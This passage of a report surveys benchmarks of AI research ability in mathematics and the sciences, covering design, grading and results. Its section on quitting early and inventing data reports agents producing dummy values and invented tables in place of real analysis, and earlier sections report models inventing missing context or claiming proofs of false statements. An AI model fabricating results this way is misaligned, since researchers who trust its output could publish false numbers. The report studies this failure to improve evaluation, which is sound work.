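| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon answered slightly more of ArXivMath's final-answer questions correctly than Opus 5.5, but scored only about half as high as Opus 5.5 on the false claims. A researcher who chose between them by their ArXivMath scores would pick the model much more likely to respond to a false claim with a supposed proof of it, or with a proof of a different statement.

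The best models have improved a great deal since BrokenArXiv began in March 2026, when Dekoninck and colleagues found that models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. GPT-6 Astra made no such claim in its 168 responses to the August edition. It called the statement false in 77 responses and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91.

This is strong evidence that a system can resist a false premise even in research mathematics. The wording partly explains the result, since it is easier to admit failure when asked to *try* to prove something than when told to show that it is true. The grader also records only whether a model calls a statement false, not whether its reasons are sound. And a researcher who hears that Astra could not find a proof still doesn't know whether one exists. But mathematicians had believed these claims or left them open until the new papers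 came out, so rejecting them in nearly half of its responses is a considerable achievement for Astra if its reasons were good.

Research plans can also be faulty, when the planned experiments could not support the intended conclusion whatever their results. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can detect this, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The model is given the hypothesis and the plan, but no results, and judges whether the experiments would adequately test the hypothesis.

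The benchmark labels 641 of the proposals as high in soundness and 458 as low, so a model that approved everything would be right 58% of the time. The labels come from reviewers who had read the full papers, and some may have marked a paper down for a fault that only its results revealed. A model given only the proposal cannot detect such a fault.

### Missing information

A solver has to work out what the answer depends on to notice that something is missing. In a simple example from Li, Kim and Wang, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The solver should ask how many she had at the start. Each problem in their benchmark lacks one fact, and the model picks from a list of questions the one that would supply it.

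OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 91% of the school mathematics problems, but for only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning problems. On the logic puzzles, models did hardly any better on the problems they could solve once given the missing fact than on the full set. Being able to solve the complete problem was evidently not enough for a model to identify what was missing.

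The logic puzzles aren't vague, however. A simple search program that worked backwards from the goal found the right question in 99.8% of them. The puzzles test how well a model searches systematically for a missing fact, which is only a small part of what a researcher does with a half-formed question. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, and a current model could write the search program itself.

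*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some are GPQA questions with everything before the final sentence deleted, which removes the information needed to answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were based on. They often made up the missing context, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

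*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but do not report it in their answers. If that is right, training rewards are part of the problem. A developer who rewards only correct answers to complete questions does not train a model to point out incomplete ones.

These models are all old, but two newer tests suggest that models still handle missing information poorly. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) has 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, and scores whether a model asks for the information, gives a conditional answer, or declines to answer. Several models did better when a number was missing than when the change affected a condition or a qualifying phrase. No model did well on all six types of change.

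*RPCBench* (2026) found a larger contrast in requests for recommendations. On average, models detected 77% of requests that relied on something the system did not support, but only 10% of underspecified ones. They tended to treat a request with a missing preference as an ordinary one. That is often reasonable when someone wants a film to watch, so the 10% may poorly predict how models treat an incomplete research problem. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model like Astra, which handles false claims well, will also detect a missing condition.

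### Whether ambiguity belongs in a test

One could object that a test of ambiguity that allows only one reply is unfair, because researchers usually clear up a vague question by talking to the person who asked it. If both readings of the 31-tile question are reasonable, a system that answers 1 has done nothing wrong, and its score depends on luck. One exchange about definitions might have cleared up many of Aletheia's misreadings. Dekoninck and colleagues list interactive problem-solving among the important abilities that their benchmarks leave out.

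A test should not require a system to guess a hidden convention. When a problem has two readings, a fair grader would give marks for stating which one the answer assumes, or for answering both.

A system has to notice that a question is unclear before it can ask about it, and a grader can judge from a single reply whether it noticed. Testing whether a system catches a false statement or a trivial reading doesn't require a conversation, because a solver can find the fault alone. Longer conversations are harder to score fairly, because two systems that ask different questions get different replies and end up working on different problems.

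Sometimes nobody is available to clarify a problem statement. First Proof's systems worked for up to a day without human contact. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians work out what he meant by comparing a statement with his other papers and considering which version would have been worth asking. Feng and colleagues planned to propose corrected statements for the 50 misread problems. An evaluator could use these to test whether a system can infer the intended problem from the faulty wording, provided it had not already seen the correction.

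## Judgement in the empirical sciences

An experiment rarely settles a question for good, as a correct proof does. Suppose a team gives a new drug to 20 mice, and the mice lose more weight than 20 untreated ones. The drug may burn fat, or it may make the mice too ill to eat. The team has to decide which explanation to test first, and each experiment uses up money and animals. The team also has to choose an analysis, including whether to leave out two mice that fell ill in the first week. Competent statisticians could disagree about leaving them out and draw different conclusions from the same data. Even if the team does everything well, the drug may not work in people.

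A benchmark still needs a grading rule, so test makers need a substitute for the certain answer. They may use a list of points that experts agreed on, simulated data with a known cause, the measured result of an experiment, or the figures in a published paper. Most of these methods grade only the outcome. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) contrasts this with grading the decisions an agent makes along the way, such as which experiments to run, whether to trust a tool's output and how to report uncertainty.

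### Expert tasks with rubrics

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes OpenAI's set of 750 tasks in the life sciences. All 173 scientists who wrote the tasks had doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The tasks cover seven kinds of work, including weighing evidence, designing experiments and explaining findings to a particular audience, and 53% come with files such as gel images, DNA sequences or spreadsheets. The scientists deliberately left the questions somewhat open. The model can browse the web but gets only one reply, so it can't ask what the scientist meant.

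The task rubrics average 25 criteria each, and a response passes if it earns 70% of the points, the same pass mark as in FrontierScience.

One task is to judge whether a mouse study gives enough evidence to support an antibody treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The antibody blocks PILRA, a protein on immune cells, but doesn't bind to the mouse version of the protein. The researchers therefore put human immune cells into the brains of mice with weakened immune systems, and the antibody reduced inflammation there. According to the rubric, this is not enough evidence, but saying so earns only 5 of the 72 points. The rest are for giving reasons. Half of the total is for reasons that concern what PILRA does outside the brain, which these mice can't show, so even a well-argued response fails if it considers only the brain.

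This tests whether a model notices what the evidence leaves out, which a proof never requires. But a rubric can also penalise a response for following instructions. Another task asks for the one or two most promising therapies for a patient with cervical cancer, with figures for the recommended targets. The rubric gives points for five possible targets, and the one shown in full is worth nine. If the others are worth the same, a model that discusses only two targets loses 27 points out of 100 and fails if it loses more than three others.

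In the first results, from mid-2026, OpenAI's specialised life science model GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6% and Grok 4.3 13.0%. There were 171 tasks that no model ever passed. GPT-Rosalind did much better on text-only tasks (45.1%) than on those with files or links (28.1%). On 109 tasks it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time, often because it missed a constraint or left a calculation incomplete. Newer models would probably score higher.

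Liu and colleagues had 453 other experts review the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that they reflected realistic work. This is good evidence of content coverage, but it doesn't show that the scores predict performance in real research. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with results from working laboratories, which nobody has yet done. They also checked a sample of the automatic marks against experts' marks, but don't report how often the two agreed.

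### Chains of analytic decisions

Unlike a rubric, a test that marks only a final number can't give credit for more than one good analysis. Li and Ho (2026) point out in *GeneBench-Pro* that this can make a benchmark look harder than it is. For example, suppose an analysis has six steps, and at each step a competent analyst has a 10% chance of making a defensible choice that the test's author didn't consider. The test would fail 47% of competent analyses. This share would grow with the number of steps, and an evaluator could easily mistake that growth for a model's trouble with long reasoning.

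Li and Ho avoid this by simulating the data. They build a dataset whose causes they know, add realistic faults, and check that plausible but wrong analyses give answers clearly different from the correct one. OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro has 129 such problems in genetics and related fields. Each has three to 13 decision points (median six) where a plausible wrong choice changes the result. The prompt specifies what to estimate but not how. An attempt passes only if every reported figure is close enough to the correct one.

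One problem concerns DRX1, a gene behind an inherited disease. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy, and then has a one in four chance. One parent has African ancestry and a negative carrier test, and the other comes from a list of potential partners. If *r* is the chance that the first parent is a carrier despite the test, and *q* is the share of carriers on the list, then:

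risk = *r* × *q* / 4

The correct value of *r* is 0.0396 and the correct risk is 0.00277, so *q* must be about 0.28. The formula is easy, and the difficulty is in estimating *r* and *q* from five tables of raw data:

1. The analyst decides which signals identify a carrier. Some signals only look like a deletion in the gene, and some pairs of markers belong to the same gene copy and should count once.
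2. Control samples show how often the test misses carriers. It is poor at detecting one deletion in people of African ancestry, and averaging over all groups hides this.
3. The analyst estimates *q* for everyone on the list. Only some of the partners have had the test, and they are not a representative sample.

GPT-5 scored below 5% when OpenAI began building the original GeneBench, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7% on the new version, and the best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 16.0%. These scores probably understate progress, because Li and Ho made more than half of the old problems harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubled from 14.4% at its low reasoning setting to 28.7% at its highest, whereas more reasoning had raised GPT-5's score on the ordinary science questions in SciReas by only 3 points.

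If each problem required six independent, equally difficult decisions, a 28.7% pass rate would mean getting each decision right about 81% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol would then fail all ten of its attempts on about 3% of the problems. It actually failed all ten on 46% of them, and solved 30% of them at least half the time. So it seems to reliably miss something in particular problems, rather than make occasional random mistakes.

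Li and Ho looked at selected runs and found that models often identify a fault in the data but don't change the analysis to deal with it. In one problem, the data measure a protein through six of its fragments, two of which respond differently from the rest to a genetic variant. GPT-5.5 corrected the readings for other faults, then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol excluded the two fragments because of their odd response.

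Simulated problems require less judgement than real data because each has one defensible answer. They also lack the documentation gaps and odd irregularities of a real study. The answer key can still contain mistakes. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems, and one expert found that the "correct" answer to a problem came from a faulty version of the method the problem was supposed to test.

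Anthropic's BioMysteryBench uses real biological data. According to Vals AI, a benchmarking company, Anthropic removes information such as a sample's origin from the data and asks the model to recover it. The correct answer is known for certain, and the model can use any method to find it. But this approach works only for facts that somebody recorded beforehand, which excludes most of the conclusions that biologists want to draw.

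### Choosing experiments

None of these tests lets a model decide what data to collect. This ability is easier to test in machine learning, where an experiment is a program that an agent can run in a few hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose such experiments and learn from the results.

To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model under test then chooses the next experiment. It can use 40 hours of computing on a single high-end processor, spread over at most 120 hours. The eight tasks, kept secret to avoid contamination, cover areas such as selecting data to train a language model and making a model resist adversarial prompts.

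The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same budget, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier compares the computing time that the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert passed that score after four hours and the model took all 40, the multiplier is 0.1.

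GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over six runs against the best human attempt. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123.

The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while models' final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months. The two trends are compatible if progress slows during a run. For example, if each doubling of computing time adds one point to the score, a model that is always one point ahead of the expert finishes only slightly higher but reaches the expert's final score in half the time.

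TasteVal doesn't seem to require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. It classified them as adjusted recipes, combinations of known techniques and some modified techniques, and none as using a newly invented component. The experts' submissions had no newly invented components either, and 72% combined known techniques. The test therefore measures how well a researcher selects from existing techniques in a limited time.

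*Unsatz* (2026) comes closer to requiring a new abstraction. Its agents investigate 80 simulated worlds without an ansatz, an assumed general form for the answer. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other agent solved more than 24. Astra used 93% of its budget. The agents built on DeepSeek and Kimi used about 90% of theirs but solved only about a third as many worlds, so Astra's advantage evidently came from choosing or interpreting experiments better.

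An agent can also improve a score without understanding why its method works. *EurekaBench* (2026) is designed to test this kind of understanding with 306 questions about the mechanisms behind 26 problems, mostly in neuroscience and astrophysics. The agents can search the web but can't open the original research.

### Reproducing whole studies

Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), in *BixBench3*, tested whether agents could carry out an entire computational study when someone else had chosen the question and the methods. They work for Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for research. Each of the 20 tasks comes from a published biology paper. The agent receives the raw data, a research objective and detailed instructions on methods, and has 24 hours to produce a set of output files. The 20 tasks require 138 output files in total.

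One task concerns a gene called *tcer-1* in the worm *C. elegans*. The agent receives genetic sequencing data from normal worms and two mutants that lack the gene. It has to measure changes in two types of RNA separately, then combine the results to find which genes the loss of *tcer-1* affects.

Software compares each output file with the published one. For a table of gene activity, it multiplies three scores between 0 and 1. Two measure how well the rows and columns match, and the third measures how well the values agree. A file passes if the product is 0.8 or above. With scores of 0.95, 1 and 0.85, the product is 0.81 and the file passes. If the values agree slightly less well, scoring 0.80, the product is 0.76 and the file fails. Koch and colleagues chose the threshold after experts had judged whether 25 files kept the biological meaning of the originals.

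In Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score in August 2026, passing an average of 48% of the files in each task. By October, Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard with 52.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 51.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 50.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 49.2%. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, so these differences are too small to rank the models reliably.

The scores don't fall steadily as the analysis gets longer. Across the original 13 models, 30% of the files made directly from raw data passed, compared with 44% of those that took two steps and 24% of those that took three or more. If accumulating errors were the only problem, the files made directly from raw data should have passed most often. Handling large files seems to be a separate difficulty, since models averaged 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data.

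Some failures also had little to do with science. Claude Opus 5 came seventh, largely because it used the wrong file format in three tasks, in one case by renaming columns. Without those tasks, it would have come second, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In PaperBench, agents do a similar job in machine learning. They have to reproduce 20 papers from scratch, including the code, and a language model marks the work on 8,316 points. *CLEAR* (2026) still used the test in November 2026, with GPT-5.4 as the marker. The best agent in early 2025 scored 21%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). On a smaller set of papers, it scored 27% and human researchers scored 41%.

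PaperBenchX, from UniPat AI, extends the idea to 93 experiments in 12 scientific fields, many of which need specialist software. 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* ("Ten models fail to reproduce papers"), reports the results for ten agents. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 59%, but it fully reproduced only 13 experiments (14%), meaning it scored above 90% on them. For 70 of the 93 experiments, no agent achieved full reproduction.

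The agents averaged more than 60% of the marks both for building the model of the experiment and for running it, but only about 43% for whether the results supported the paper's conclusion.

### What step-by-step feedback changes

Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts in TasteVal but reproduced only half the files in BixBench3, where the instructions specify the methods. This is surprising because following a plan should be easier than making one.

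Feedback probably explains much of the difference. In TasteVal, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the model can drop any idea that doesn't raise the score. In BixBench3, the agent can see that a program has crashed, but not that its table differs from the published one.

Suppose each of an agent's ideas has only a 10% chance of improving the score. After 20 independent attempts, the agent has an 88% chance of finding at least one improvement, and it can use the score to choose which idea to keep. A much more careful agent might get each step of a reproduction right 90% of the time, but it would have only a 53% chance of getting six steps right. Repeating the analysis doesn't help much, because the agent has no score for telling which version is correct.

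In one PaperBenchX task, GPT-6 Astra had to simulate eight small antennas inside a phone. It wrote a key dimension into its parameter file, but the software simulated a structure that didn't use it. Both simulations still finished normally and some of the results matched the paper, so Astra had no warning that it had simulated the wrong antenna.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by repeating four TasteVal tasks without giving the models the scoring rule, the validation data or any scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had seen their scores. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell by the same proportion as Opus 5.0's, it would drop from 2.3 to about 1.1, roughly level with the best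 expert.

The models partly made up for the missing scores by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, but scores on that data were often a poor guide to the real score. The test is arguably more realistic without the scores than in its original form, because researchers also usually have to devise their own measures of progress.

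Extra time also seems to help more when there is a score. In 43% of its TasteVal runs, Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 of the 40 hours. On scored machine-learning tasks, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports that its agent's medal rate rose from 70.7% with 24 hours to 76.0% with 48, though with only one run at each length.

Koch and colleagues note that agents on PaperBench had up to 36 hours but mostly stopped improving after the first hour. In PaperBenchX, Fable 5.1 scored almost as well as Astra with about a third as many interactions. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) simulates real laboratories and charges agents for experiments. It retested Opus 5.5 with twice the budget on eight tasks that the model had failed after using nearly all its original budget, and the model passed only two.

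However, fast feedback does not guarantee success. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared AI agents with human experts on an earlier set of scored research tasks. The agents beat the experts when both had two hours but fell behind when both had eight. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and although most were no better than the starting solution, a few were very good. The agents seem to have relied on quick trial and error. They date from 2024, and Opus 5.5's lead in TasteVal suggests that newer models use long runs much better.

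Researchers can also misread a score, because results vary by chance between runs. The strongest experts in TasteVal measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than the variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn concluded that models were still worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant.

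The results of TasteVal and BixBench3 also differ partly because TasteVal compares models with people, whereas BixBench3 compares their output with a published file. Koch and colleagues give no score for biologists working from the same instructions. People might not reproduce all the files either, since human researchers scored only 41% on part of PaperBench. BixBench3 is good evidence that agents are unreliable at reproducing studies, but it doesn't show that they are worse at it than people.

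### Quitting early and inventing data

To find out how BixBench3 runs failed, Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records and assign each run up to ten labels from a fixed list. Stopping early and repeating a failed command without changing the approach were each about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs. Only one of the 65 highest-scoring runs stopped early, and none got stuck repeating a failed command.

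Some agents made up output in place of results from the real data. The label for this covers dummy values, empty files and numbers from a formula the agent wrote. It was also more common in low-scoring runs, which suggests that agents tend to invent data when the analysis has already gone wrong. GPT-5.5, itself one of the 13 models tested, assigned all these labels, so the counts depend on how well it could recognise fabrication.

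The BixBench3 score hardly distinguishes inventing data from giving up. A missing file gets zero, and an invented table will almost always fail too. But inventing data can do more harm, because a plausible table of false numbers could end up in a paper, while another scientist can see that a file is missing. First Proof dealt with a similar problem by giving wrong proofs negative marks and blank answers zero. An empirical benchmark could also give negative marks for invented data, provided somebody checked where the numbers came from.

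Carelessness can have a similar effect even when a model invents nothing. In another PaperBenchX antenna task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash corrected the direction of a port after its last complete simulation but didn't rerun everything, so its final results came from a different set-up from the one it submitted. It scored zero for scientific validation, although it had finished all three required simulations.

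### What the tests leave out

These tests cover OpenAI's four abilities unevenly:

| Test | Long chains | Choosing abstractions | Ambiguity | Expert scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | Short, about four steps | Rarely | Yes, in the wording | Partly, through a rubric |
| GeneBench-Pro | Yes | Partly, in choosing a statistical method | Little, since each question has one answer | No |
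| TasteVal | Yes | Partly, among known techniques | Little, unless scores are hidden | No |
| BixBench3 | Yes | No, the methods are given | Little | No |
| PaperBenchX | Yes | Rarely, since the paper supplies the approach | Little | Partly, through a rubric |

The longer tests contain little ambiguity, while LifeSciBench includes it but requires only short reasoning. A research project usually involves both ambiguity and long reasoning, and an early misreading can waste weeks of work.

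All five tests also give the agent its research question, so they don't test whether it can choose a good one. Anthropic tested a related skill with TASTE, in which a model reads 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time, so a model that scored much higher might only be better at predicting this group's opinions. TASTE also measures preference before anyone has done the research, so the preferred proposal could still turn out to be the worse one.

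A six-day study described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* tested something closer to a whole research project. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same open problems as two human teams preparing conference papers. It had a computing budget but no scientific help. The agent did a lot of engineering and wrote two papers, but it made no substantive progress on either problem, and experts rejected both papers. This is only one agent on two problems, and newer models might do better. But Opus 4.8 was nearly as efficient as the best experts in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84, so its success on set tasks with quick scores evidently didn't carry over to these two projects.

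None of the tests involves physical laboratory work. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) had agents experiment on simulated biological systems because, they say, real experiments take too much expertise, time and equipment. ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) also uses simulation, in virtual worlds with three to six instruments each, and warns that these are not real laboratories.

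A simulated instrument follows the rules its programmer wrote, but in a real laboratory a chemical may have degraded or a sample may be mislabelled, and nobody has listed the possible faults in advance. A biologist who gets a strange result has to decide whether to believe it, repeat the experiment or take the equipment apart. GeneBench-Pro tests part of this skill by hiding faults in its data, but the agents it tests can't take another measurement.

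## Unsolved problems as test questions

In almost every test described so far, somebody knew the answer before the AI system started. First Proof's contributors had their own proofs, and BixBench3's makers had the published files. Known answers make marking easier, but they can leak, and a system that finds one may have added nothing to human knowledge. Some evaluators therefore use unsolved problems.

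Adamczewski and Bloom give two reasons for this. A model can't reproduce a complete solution from the literature if none exists. Also, a system that solves an open problem has done research, so nobody has to infer its research ability from a score on other tasks.

Calling a problem "open" only means that nobody who keeps track of it knows of a solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's Erdős site changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of them had been solved years before their status changed.

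### What announced breakthroughs leave out

By August 2026, the best-known evidence came from announcements. OpenAI announced in May that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5, and on 1 August OpenAI published ten more results. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an existence proof, meaning that they show AI can make important contributions to mathematics, but not how often it succeeds.

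Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, objected that most of the evidence did not come from controlled conditions. Tao named four weaknesses, and Adamczewski and Bloom added the last one below:

- **Reporting bias:** companies announce successes and not failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.
- **Undisclosed cost:** companies often don't reveal the number of attempts or the computing they used.
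- **Human guidance:** mathematicians may have steered the model through prompts and hints.
- **Overlap with the literature:** part of the solution may already have been in print.
- **No comparison across models:** nobody gives different models the same problems under the same conditions.

OpenAI's ten August results show how much the first two matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of tokens, or $200 each. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If that was true and the failures cost as much as the successes, each solution cost about $10,000 with failures included. Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1–5%, also without good evidence.

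### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid these weaknesses. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems on his site that were still open in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. By his rough estimate, AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

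Open problems have no answer key, so two older benchmarks, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, use problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a particular graph or polynomial. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which doesn't fit that format. FrontierMath Erdős instead gives the model a conjecture stated in Lean, and the model must prove or disprove it in Lean.

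Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, but it can use mathematical software and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

Epoch AI published the first results on 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), while two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Astra's two successful attempts cost $465 together, but its 66 failed attempts also used up their budgets. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000 on average.

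Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, which don't count towards its score. These brought the total to five problems and cost more than $220,000:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
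| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every choice of numbers has a different total. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

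Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, but solved none of 56 of the other problems in a total of 172 attempts. An average success rate is therefore a poor predictor of its chances on a particular problem.

The benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom's test lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it isn't comparable with Astra's 3%. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

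### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

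The model made progress on about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. The release answers some of the criticisms of earlier announcements:

| Weakness | What OpenAI disclosed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | The approximate number of problems attempted | OpenAI did not publish a fixed list in advance |
| Cost | Average computing per result | The average doesn't show what the failures cost |
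| Human guidance | Most results came from one prompt to one agent | Only ten results came with their prompts |
| Overlap with the literature | The manuscripts, for others to check | Experts still have to judge what is new |
| Comparison across models | Nothing | No other model attempted the same 4,000 problems |

In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the cost including failures was about eleven times higher, or $1,000 to $11,000 per result. Astra's cost of $10,000 for each Erdős problem falls within that range.

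Some results can also cost far more than the average. One manuscript proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern the distribution of the prime numbers, never have a real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure. The result was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's Lean proof settled six weeks later.

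OpenAI says most of the results came from a single prompt (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). This makes heavy human guidance unlikely, but without the prompts nobody can check whether some of them suggested an approach.

The overlap with the literature is harder to judge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative". The model found uses for the technique that he had not. This is good evidence that it can choose among existing abstractions, but not that it can invent one.

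### A random sample of conjectures

Bloom picked unusually hard problems, and Leech and colleagues describe OpenAI's 4,000 as major. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) examined how models do on ordinary conjectures. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and used language models to filter out those already settled. They then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each.

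Three OpenAI models worked on the conjectures in turn. The first received the whole paper and could search the web. Each later model received only the conjectures that were still unresolved, with the necessary definitions and the earlier attempts.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
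| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures (62.5%). If the median costs were typical, the total cost was about $400, little more than the cost of one attempt at an Erdős problem.

But no expert checked the answers, so 62.5% is not a rate of solved problems. Each answer was reviewed by a fresh copy of the model that produced it, and 84% passed. The copy may miss the same errors as the original. If it passed 70% of wrong answers and failed 5% of sound ones, an 84% pass rate would mean that only 56% of the answers were sound.

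Many answers were also less impressive than "solved conjecture" suggests. Of the counterexamples that passed review from the first two models, the reviewing model classified about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. One was a graph with a single point. Some exploited the absence of a condition that the authors had probably left out by accident, much as Aletheia did with misstated Erdős problems. Nine of the proofs from the first pass were of conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, though three of these included an independent argument.

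Astra's counterexamples seemed more substantial. The reviewing model classified five of the six as nontrivial modifications of known constructions. Seven of Astra's eleven proofs built on the earlier models' failed attempts, so those attempts sometimes contained real progress. Jenne and colleagues could not predict which ones did from their length or number of intermediate results. Unresolved attempts often read as if they were close to a solution.

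The models in the study also rarely tried to invent new concepts. In 340 of the 410 responses, the model introduced no definitions of its own. This doesn't show that the models were unable to invent useful concepts, because a good proof often needs no new definitions.

The study largely avoids three of the weaknesses Tao describes, because it counts every attempt and reports its costs and prompts. But it doesn't compare models fairly, since the later ones tried only the conjectures the earlier ones had failed to resolve. Authors sometimes publish a conjecture they have barely tried to prove, which probably explains the study's high success rate. In contrast, mathematicians have worked on most of Bloom's 68 problems for decades.

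### What earlier scores predicted

These results test OpenAI's claim that benchmarks can miss the hardest parts of research. Models began to solve important open problems within months of doing well on FrontierMath, whereas if the claim is right, a model could have saturated the benchmark without being able to do research mathematics.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* predicted, partly from benchmark scores, that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved. AI systems had struggled with high school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant for top experts. The prediction was also based on a few Erdős problems that AI had already solved.

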